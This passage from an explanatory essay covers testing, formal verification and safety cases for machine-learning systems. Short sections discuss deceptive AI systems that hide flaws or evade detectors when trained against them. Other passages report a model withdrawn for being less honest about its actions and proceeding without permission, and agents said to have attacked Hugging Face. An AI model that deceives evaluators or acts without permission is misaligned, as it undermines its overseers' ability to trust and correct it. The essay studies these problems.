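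Their guarantee covers only a fixed group of variants. It doesn't apply if a company uses the leaderboard's results to design its next variant, which is how incremental testing normally works.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even an accurate test score leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose two classifiers of cats and dogs both get 92% on a test set in which 2% of the photographs were taken at night. Model A misclassifies 8% of the daytime photographs and 8% of the night ones. Model B misclassifies about 6% of the daytime photographs and all of the night ones. If half of a customer's photographs were taken at night, Model A still has an error rate of 8%, while Model B's is 53%.

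This problem is known as *underspecification* and is the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). The training data, the learning algorithm and the test together do not determine which of several different models the builder gets. Whether the builder gets Model A or Model B might depend on a random seed or on a setting that does not affect the test score. Testing on more photographs, with 2% still taken at night, would measure the 92% score more precisely but would still not distinguish the two models.

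Models with equal scores do not always differ this much. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, models with similar accuracy on the old pictures usually lost similar amounts of accuracy on the new ones. But the new pictures differed only mildly from the old ones, because they came from the same sources and, for ImageNet, from a similar period. A customer's pictures may differ much more if the camera or lighting is different.

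Builders can reduce the problem by testing each important condition separately, but they need enough data for each one. Out of 1,000 test photographs, only 20 would be taken at night, and for 20 items the PAC formula gives a margin of error of 30 percentage points at 95% confidence. If builders then tune on the night photographs, those scores will have the same selection bias as any others.

### Discarding or patching models that fail a safety test

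Safety tests are also subject to this bias, and how much evidence a later pass provides depends on how the builder responds to a failure. Suppose 10% of candidate models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 90% of the flawed models and never fails a sound one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are flawed, and the test catches 90 of them.

One builder discards the failures and draws new candidates in the same way. Another patches each failed model until it passes, but half the patches only hide the flaw from the test. The 55 flawed models in the last row of the table are the ten that the test missed and the 45 whose flaws were hidden by patches.

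| Response to a failure | Models that pass | Flawed models among them | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it and draw again | 910 of the first 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Patch it | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

Of the new candidates in the first row, the same 1.1% of those that pass are flawed, so replacing the 90 failures does not change the result. The patched models all pass the test, but five times as many of them are flawed. Patching is safer than replacement only if a patched model is less likely to contain a hidden flaw than a fresh model that has passed, which in this example means that fewer than 1.1% of patches can hide the flaw. If 90% of candidates were initially flawed, 47% of fresh models that passed would be flawed, so even a mediocre patch might be better than replacement.

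The builder often can't tell which patches worked. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* considers developers who change the training of a deceptive AI system and then see fewer deceptive acts. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at predicting when they would catch it. Each would produce the same improvement in the test results.

Some AI safety researchers therefore distinguish *validating* against a detector from *training* against it. In validation, the builder runs the detector at the end and discards any model that fails. In training, the detector's output becomes part of the loss, so gradient descent makes whatever small change lets the model pass. If hiding a flaw takes a smaller change than removing it, training will tend to hide it. On this view, builders should save a good detector for the final check.

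A reply titled *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* rejects this as a general rule. In its title, "alignment" means behaving as the developers intend, and a "proxy" is an imperfect test for that. It uses Bayes' rule, which in the terms of the example above is

odds(sound, given a pass) = [P(pass if sound) / P(pass if flawed)] × odds(sound)

The odds that a candidate is sound start at 9 to 1. A sound model is ten times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so a pass raises the odds to 90 to 1. Training on the test can change both that ratio and the starting odds. Suppose it makes the test useless, so that every model passes, but raises the share of sound models to 99%. The odds are then 99 to 1, slightly better than the 90 to 1 from saving the test for the end. If the share rises only to 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, which is much worse.

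According to the reply, training on a test might help most early on, before a model is capable enough to fake its answers. The reply gives no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often this would help. It does show that the outcome depends on a second quantity as well as the damage to the test.

The reply also points out that repeated candidates are not independent. Suppose the flaw comes from the training recipe, so that 10% of recipes always produce flawed models and the others never do. If the builder keeps retraining with the same recipe and new random seeds, even a bad recipe will eventually produce a model that passes. In that case 10% of accepted models are flawed, the same as with no test. The share falls to 1.1% only if the builder switches to a new recipe after a failure. The reply recommends using failures to learn which training ideas are bad and dropping them, but a developer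 may be able to afford only a few full-size training runs.

A high pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test's *sensitivity*, the share of flaws it catches. *calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on a test with 60% sensitivity to the same pass rate on a test with 99% sensitivity. If sound models always pass, about 2.1% of the models that passed the first test are flawed, but only 0.03% of those that passed the second. Builders can estimate sensitivity by creating models with known flaws and counting how many the test catches. The estimate applies only to similar flaws, and it can become too high once builders patch models to pass the test.

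A second test that played no part in the patching can find some of the flaws that the patches hid. Suppose it also catches 90% of flaws, independently of the first test. It would find about 50 of the 55 flawed models in the patched group and reduce the share of flawed models to about 0.6%. If the patches also hid the flaws from the second test, it would find only nine of the ten flawed models that the first test had missed, and the share would still be about 4.6%. To find out which case applies, researchers could train models with known flaws against one detector and measure how much worse other detectors become.

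Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more favourable to using detectors repeatedly. It argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that researchers could study ways to remove misalignment by iterating against the detectors, or even training against them. More robust detectors would make this more useful.

The same article warns that researchers might make any model look misaligned if they search enough. For example, if a sound model gives a suspicious answer to one prompt in 1,000, a researcher who tries 3,000 independent prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer. Reporting only that answer would be as misleading as reporting only the best of 1,000 scores, so readers also need to know how many prompts the researcher tried.

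## Proving properties of the trained model itself

A test counts failures only among the inputs that somebody tried. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that this gives a lower bound on how many inputs fail. Anyone defending a system against attackers needs an upper bound, which a proof can give because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Builders also can't overfit to a proof, because a valid proof holds no matter how many candidate models they tried first.

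### Five things a proof can be about

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write a verification theorem for an AI system as a conditional statement that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The same form fits proofs about a system's parts and history. Suppose a company is building a car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians and brakes for them.

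| What the proof is about | φ, what it assumes | ψ, what it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | The loss is convex and its curvature stays below a known limit | Gradient descent approaches the lowest possible loss |
| The code | The processor and the compiler work as documented | The program carries out gradient descent exactly as defined |
| The trained model | The camera picture differs from a given picture by at most two shades per pixel | The network still answers "pedestrian" |
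| The development process | The company's records are accurate | Nobody used the test data to choose settings |
| The system in its environment | Pedestrians, roads and sensors behave as in a stated model | The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian |

Proving the property in one row does not prove the property in the next. Correct code can run a convergent algorithm and still return a network that misses pedestrians, and a network's resistance to small changes in an image does not help if mud covers the camera.

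Proofs about code already exist for substantial programs. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers checked mathematically against a specification. A similar proof about SmolLM3's training code could have caught the bug that gave every processor the same random seed, if someone had specified that the seeds must differ. But unlike ordinary software, which runs on a machine its designers know completely, a robot or a car operates in an environment its designers only partly know.

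According to Russell and colleagues, a verified system can still go wrong in two ways. The assumption φ may be false, or the system may satisfy the requirement ψ and still do something its owners don't want. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible can do so by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

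### Does trial and error make a system unverifiable?

The earlier sections support the following argument.

1. A proof about a learning algorithm establishes only what follows from its assumptions.
2. The finished system's behaviour also depends on choices that those assumptions leave open, such as the settings, the data and the prompt.
3. So a proof about the algorithm does not verify the system.

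The support vector machine is an example, because its convexity theorem held for both good and bad settings. The conclusion is sound, but it does not imply that a system found by trial and error cannot be verified.

That step doesn't follow, because a proof about the finished model need not depend on how anyone found it. Someone could guess that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, and anyone could confirm it by multiplying. Similarly, a trained network is a fixed list of numbers and operations, and a mathematician can reason about it without any theory of gradient descent. How useful this is in practice depends on what people can prove about trained networks.

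### A verifier's calculation, by hand

A *neural-network verifier* is a program that takes a trained network, a range for each input and a requirement on the output. It returns either a proof that the requirement holds throughout those ranges or a *counterexample*, a combination of input values within those ranges that violates the requirement. If it runs out of time, it returns neither.

Take a network with a single input *x*, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, and two neurons that replace negative results with zero:

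h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The output *y* must stay above zero. The inputs 0, 1 and 2 give 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, but these three tests leave infinitely many other inputs unchecked.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, sends the whole range through the network at once. If *x* lies between 0 and 2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The method computes a lower bound on *y* by combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is below zero, so the method has proved nothing. But no input gives −0.5, because h₁ is 0 only when *x* is 0, and h₂ is 1 only when *x* is 2. The method ignores that both neurons depend on the same *x*.

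One remedy is to split the range and treat each half separately.

| Range of *x* | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

In both halves *y* is at least 0.5, which proves the requirement for every *x* from 0 to 2. If the requirement had been that *y* stays above 1, the input 0 would have been a counterexample.

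Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in *x* instead of a fixed number. Over the full range, h₁ equals *x* and h₂ is never more than *x*/2, so *y* is at least *x*/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. This proof doesn't require splitting the range. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the two remedies. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it computes a straight-line bound, splits the range if the result is inconclusive, and repeats. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

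The number of pieces can still become too large to check one by one. Each neuron of this kind is either at zero or above it, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers rule out most combinations many at a time, but the general problem is NP-hard.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on five groups of problems. Average time limits are the group's total time divided by the number of problems.

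| Network | Weights | Requirement | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule over a range of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted flows break the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
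| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The class stays the same under small changes to the picture | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when one or more pixels change | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every problem within the time limit. In 47 of the 186 problems, the tools found a counterexample, which showed that the network broke the rule being tested.

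These shares don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a builder's own network. The people who proposed the TinyImageNet and transformer problems had removed those that a basic method could solve, leaving harder ones. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, which helps explain how a verifier can handle so many weights.

Even VGGNet16 is more than 7,000 times smaller than Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The vision transformers belong to the same family as language models, but they have only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of the verification problems involving them unsolved. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that most research verifies simple networks that poorly reflect the ones people use.

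Verifiers also have settings, and the teams chose their own for the competition. Unlike repeated testing, trying different settings doesn't weaken the evidence, because a valid proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The extra proofs may be correct, but these problems are poorly suited to exposing mistakes because their designers had removed cases in which an attack could find a counterexample. A faulty tool that always reported "proved" might therefore look perfect. On other problems, ACT gave ten answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

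The organisers therefore include some problems whose answers they already know. One set consists of logic puzzles with known solutions, converted into networks. Another contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. On that set, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and a tool called NeuralSAT gave eight.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but starting with 100 million, subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore disagree about a network's output. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that broke a requirement on one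 machine but not on another. The competition's 2026 rules specified which software version to use for checking counterexamples and allowed an output error of up to 0.0001.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs, which uses rounded arithmetic, and an attacker could exploit the difference. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a test with planted backdoors in which a method in α,β-CROWN that ignores rounding wrongly reported 97% of the pictures as safe. Verifiers can allow for rounding, as the tool PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

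### Requirements that nobody can write down

No verifier can prove that a cat-and-dog classifier answers "cat" for every photograph of a cat, because nobody has a formula that defines which images show cats. Researchers instead start from one labelled photograph and ask the verifier to prove that small changes to it don't alter the classifier's answer.

Such a proof covers far more than any test could. If every pixel of a grey 64 by 64 picture can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3^4096 possible pictures, a number with almost 2,000 digits. A person would see them all as the same photograph. Goodfellow and Papernot note that nobody can list all the natural pictures that would need such a proof. They add that researchers allow only small changes because people agree that these shouldn't change the label, although the full set of pictures that deserve that label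 is larger and has a less regular shape.

The competition's safeNLP problems come closer to a requirement that matters to users. They concern small classifiers that might, for example, recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The researchers reworded the sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds per problem, finding 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

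Even a proof here covers only the classifier. A new wording may fall outside the box, and some counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces. Dolcetti and colleagues criticize most work for verifying models instead of whole systems, which include the steps that prepare the data. They also note that requirements are harder to define for models that generate text or pictures than for models that choose a label.

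For small networks with clear requirements, the fourth step of the argument is false. ACAS Xu is as easy to verify after a thousand training runs as after one. But tuning does increase the total computing needed for verification. Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as a one-time computation, which is true only until the model changes. When Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers for the 2026 competition, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer. Those problems alone took about 35 days of computing, and a builder who adjusted the learning rate and retrained would have to run the whole verification again.

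### Training networks to be provable

*Certified training* makes networks easier to verify. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training picture, while certified training calculates an upper bound on the loss over all permitted changes to the picture, usually by interval bound propagation, and lowers that bound. In the two-neuron example, it would try to raise the lower bound of −0.5 on *y* rather than the value of *y* at one particular *x*.

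This adds more settings. One successful method, MTL-IBP, minimizes

α × (upper limit on the loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on the worst picture an attack finds)

Besides the learning rate and the other usual settings, the builder has to choose α, the size of the permitted changes during training, and the number of passes through the data over which to introduce them. These additional settings control a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer.

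Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that most researchers had tuned these methods by hand and reported one configuration. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same search budget and used Bayesian optimization to find its best trade-offs. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both kinds of accuracy. Recent progress also turned out to be much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, just as many optimizers' speed-ups shrank when compared with a well-tuned AdamW.

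Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained with MTL-IBP. A change of 2/255 means each pixel value can move by two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

| Data and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
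| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The ordinary ResNet18 that Bazinet and colleagues tested classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The certified networks of standard width scored 11 percentage points lower with the smaller permitted change and 37 points lower with the larger one. Their different design may explain some of the gap, but Kaulen and colleagues confirm that certified training generally gives much lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

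The wide network shows how proofs become harder as networks grow. Its certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but that doesn't prove it is less robust, because the verifier reached no result for twice as many pictures. If every undecided picture for both networks were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A builder who needs the proof would still choose the standard network.

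### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a programme for proving properties of a whole AI system in its environment. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and supplies φ. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and supplies ψ. A *verifier* then produces a proof that others can check. If certainty isn't possible, the proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

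Supporters argue that testing is weak because a capable system may meet situations that no tester thought of, and may behave differently once it is in use. They answer the objection about size by arguing that nobody has to prove anything about a model with a trillion weights if it only proposes a plan or a small controller, and a simple, trustworthy program rejects every proposal that lacks a valid proof. Checking such a proof can be easy even if finding it is hard.

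Some VNN-COMP problems already follow this pattern on a small scale. In one group, the verifier must prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems. The world model is another small neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion. If it imitates that motion badly in a gust of wind, the proof remains valid for the model, but the real drone may crash.

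AI may also reduce the labour of verification. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It could still have undetected bugs, since the correct answers to most problems are unknown. It would help to require every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

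Critics doubt that anyone can supply the other two parts. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that because proofs are about symbols, they give strong guarantees about the world only if the symbols describe it accurately. For threats such as engineered diseases, he thinks nobody has good enough models of human biology. Dolcetti and colleagues add that a system is only as strong as its weakest component, so the proof would have to cover every component and every interaction between them. Russell and colleagues themselves describe a difficulty with self-modifying AI systems. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable.

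A weaker version of the programme does not require proof where a world model is too uncertain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm, so that a guardrail can block the action if the risk is too high. The Scientist AI does not act in the world itself. With this approach, nobody has to write an exact model by hand, but the protection depends on how accurate a learned model's estimates are.

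The two sides disagree more about which tasks allow someone to write φ and ψ than about the mathematics. Engineers can write them for a drone's flight or the limits of a power grid, and can improve their model when a flight or a fault shows that it was wrong. The safeNLP problems cover one narrow requirement on a classifier with about 4,000 weights, which is far less than a full specification for a language model that answers questions from strangers.

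## Testing and certifying a system that keeps being changed

Nobody has a full specification for a self-driving car or a language model, so nobody can prove that one is safe. Developers rely instead on tests and on records of how they built the system. Much of this evidence concerns a single version, and developers replace that version whenever they tune the system.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a high *p* is hard to believe, because it would have made such a clean run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance, the highest believable *p* satisfies

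(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. So n × p ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three* in statistics, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials at most one time in twenty. The PAC formula needs about 18,000 trials for the same one-point margin, because it doesn't take into account that there were no failures.

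### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers programs such as aircraft controls, for which the permitted chance of failure is between 10^−7 and 10^−9 on a flight of one to ten hours. To show a rate of one failure per 10^9 hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

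Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten a second, they can test years of use in minutes. Engineers cannot do this for a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs every second. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

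Self-driving cars are judged against human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To show they meet this standard, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

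The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road, when the public is already exposed to the risk.

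### What a retune changes

In ordinary software, engineers divide a program into modules so they can change one without changing the others. Machine learning weakens these boundaries. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything", which they applied to inputs, settings, the choice of training data and almost any other adjustment.

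For example, a model estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera and a radar, and training has given each a weight of one half. If the radar reads ten metres too far, the estimate is five metres too far. The builder then removes the camera and retrains the model, which raises the radar's weight to one. The same radar fault now causes an error of ten metres, although the radar and its software have not changed.

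Engineers guard against such surprises with *regression testing*, running the old tests again on every new version. They need to compare the results item by item, because a version with a higher score can still make new mistakes. If the old version gets 1,840 of 2,000 items right and the new one gets 1,850, the new version may have corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 50 others, and any of those 50 could be dangerous. The tests also cover only problems that somebody thought to include, and they become less informative if builders tune the system to pass them.

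Regression testing can still stop a bad update. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview about one such case with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it behaves as people want. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. GPT-6 Astra's safety record would therefore have been a poor guide to how its successor behaved.

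### Can an earlier version's record count?

On the strict view, a clean safety record is evidence only about the software version that produced it. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the driving calculation works by "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Consider 10,000 cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year and receive new software every month. Each version covers ten million miles. If there are no deaths in those miles, the record shows only that the version causes fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 28 times the human rate. After 28 months the fleet has driven more than 275 million miles, but each version has driven only ten million of them.

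The strict view wastes information if an update hardly changes the system, so others would give earlier evidence partial credit. They could justify this by measuring how much the update changed the system's behaviour. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's plus the rate at which the two behave differently, as in the bound by Bazinet and colleagues. A car company could replay recorded drives through both versions without putting anyone at risk. But to show that the update adds at most one failure per 100 million miles, the replay has to cover 300 million miles without any difference in behaviour. A retrained network is unlikely to match its predecessor that closely, so the method suits small repairs that leave almost every output unchanged. Even for those, replaying a recording can't reveal how other drivers would have reacted to a new manoeuvre.

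An assessor may also give partial credit because they judge the new version to be better. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), by Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues, shows that this reasoning can go wrong even if the judgement is certainly true. Suppose the assessor thinks the old version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 trials. The new version is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 trials, so it is never worse. The new version then passes 1,000 trials.

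If the assessor carries over the old beliefs, the clean run almost rules out a fault, and the expected failure rate is about 0.4 per million. But the improvement made any remaining fault harder to find. A fault that shows up once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of staying hidden in a run of 1,000. The correct expected rate is about 270 per million, some 600 times higher.

To build a *reliability growth model*, engineers repeatedly test a program until it fails and repair it, then fit a curve to the failure rates of earlier versions and extend it to the latest one. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. To reach a failure probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight, the engineers would have to remove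 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. The estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, an assumption that failed for learning rates in some scaling studies.

Some evidence carries over more easily because it concerns parts of the system other than the trained model. If a builder changes only the learning rate, earlier checks of the data labels and tests of the brakes remain valid, but test scores and formal proofs for the old weights don't apply to the new ones. Before accepting an older result as evidence, an assessor needs to know what the builder changed, whether the result depended on it, and whether people will use the new version in the same conditions. The assessor can't answer those questions without a complete record of changes.

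### Why safety engineers and model builders disagree

Freezing the system would preserve the safety evidence, but it can make the system less safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, considers machines that work in an "open world", where new things keep appearing. If a new kind of vehicle reaches the roads, the developer of a self-driving car has to collect examples, retrain the vision system and adjust how the car responds. The committee calls this continuing cycle an "outer loop" and treats it as a requirement. The changes needed to keep such a system safe also make some of the earlier safety evidence out of date.

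The committee describes two communities with different methods and cultures. Its best-known comparison sets an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet against an error rate of 10^−9 for safety-critical systems. The two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, though the first is per picture and safety engineers usually state the second per hour or per flight. The 97.0% is also generous, because it counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. It comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, which got about 84% with one guess. The gap is enormous on any of these measures, and the committee says that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close it.

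Safety engineers traditionally follow the *V-model*. They write requirements and a design on the way down the left side of the V, build the system at the bottom, and check it against each requirement on the way up the right side. A learned component has no written specification to check it against. According to the National Academies, its specification is in effect the set of training examples, which is always incomplete.

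The committee's suggested remedy starts with a catalogue of situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each one, the designers state how much training data the component needs and how that data should vary. They work this out by collecting some data, training trial models and plotting accuracy against the amount of data, so trial and error becomes an official part of writing the requirements. A separate team then collects its own data for the final checks, which keeps that data away from the people who do the tuning.

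The committee also suggests adding safeguards, such as radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), for when the camera fails. If three devices each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of a million inputs. If the failures had been independent, any given pair would have failed together about once in two million inputs, but the versions failed together much more often. A camera and a lidar have less in common than two programs for the same task, but thick fog can impair both.

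### What regulators ask for

Nobody can test software for 340,000 years, so aviation regulators have long judged it largely by how carefully a company developed it. The rules for machine learning extend that approach. The table compares the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the main standards for road vehicles.

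| | EASA: learning assurance | FDA: predetermined change control plan | Road-vehicle standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance, second issue in March 2024; draft rules published for comment in November 2025 | In US law since December 2022; final guidance in December 2024, reissued in August 2025 | ISO 26262 (2018), UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) |
| Settings | Record and justify the choice of model, learning algorithm and settings | State what retraining may change in the model | Support design decisions with evidence |
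| Data | Keep training, validation and test data apart, and show that they represent the intended use | Explain how the company will collect new data and protect the test data | State what data the intended driving conditions require |
| Changes | Keep data, code and models under version control | Make only the changes described in the plan, and only if they pass its tests | Assess the effect of each change and update the safety argument |

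These texts regulate how a company chooses its settings and what it writes down, but none prescribes a learning rate or a number of layers. In its guidance, EASA also asks for a statistical bound on performance with new data. For a large network, an untouched test set will usually give the tightest bound, as it did for the ResNet18 that Bazinet and colleagues studied.

EASA's guidance covers models that finish learning before they enter service. The FDA's plans deal more directly with repeated change. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in X-rays might have a plan that allows retraining whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan would set out the data, the tests and the accuracy required. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release such an update without a new application. If an update fails the tests, the company doesn't release it and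 records the failure. Any change outside the plan may need a new application.

The FDA takes the update process into account but still requires every retrained version to pass its own tests. A good history of updates could not replace those tests. If 20 updates have caused no serious problem, the exact version of the rule of three shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 14% of such updates cause one. Even that limit applies to the next update only if it resembles the previous 20. Retraining repeatedly until a version passes would also bring back the selection problem.

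The road-vehicle standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. UL 4600, for self-driving vehicles, has the most direct requirement for a *safety case*, which supports each claim about safety with evidence and reasoning. The National Academies committee considers all this guidance progress, but finds that safety-critical uses of machine learning still need new standards, regulations and testing methods.

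### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of *frontier* models, the most capable AI models of their time, have begun to borrow the idea of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a system's deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends safety cases to developers and governments, but lists what still had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions.

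OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training in September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

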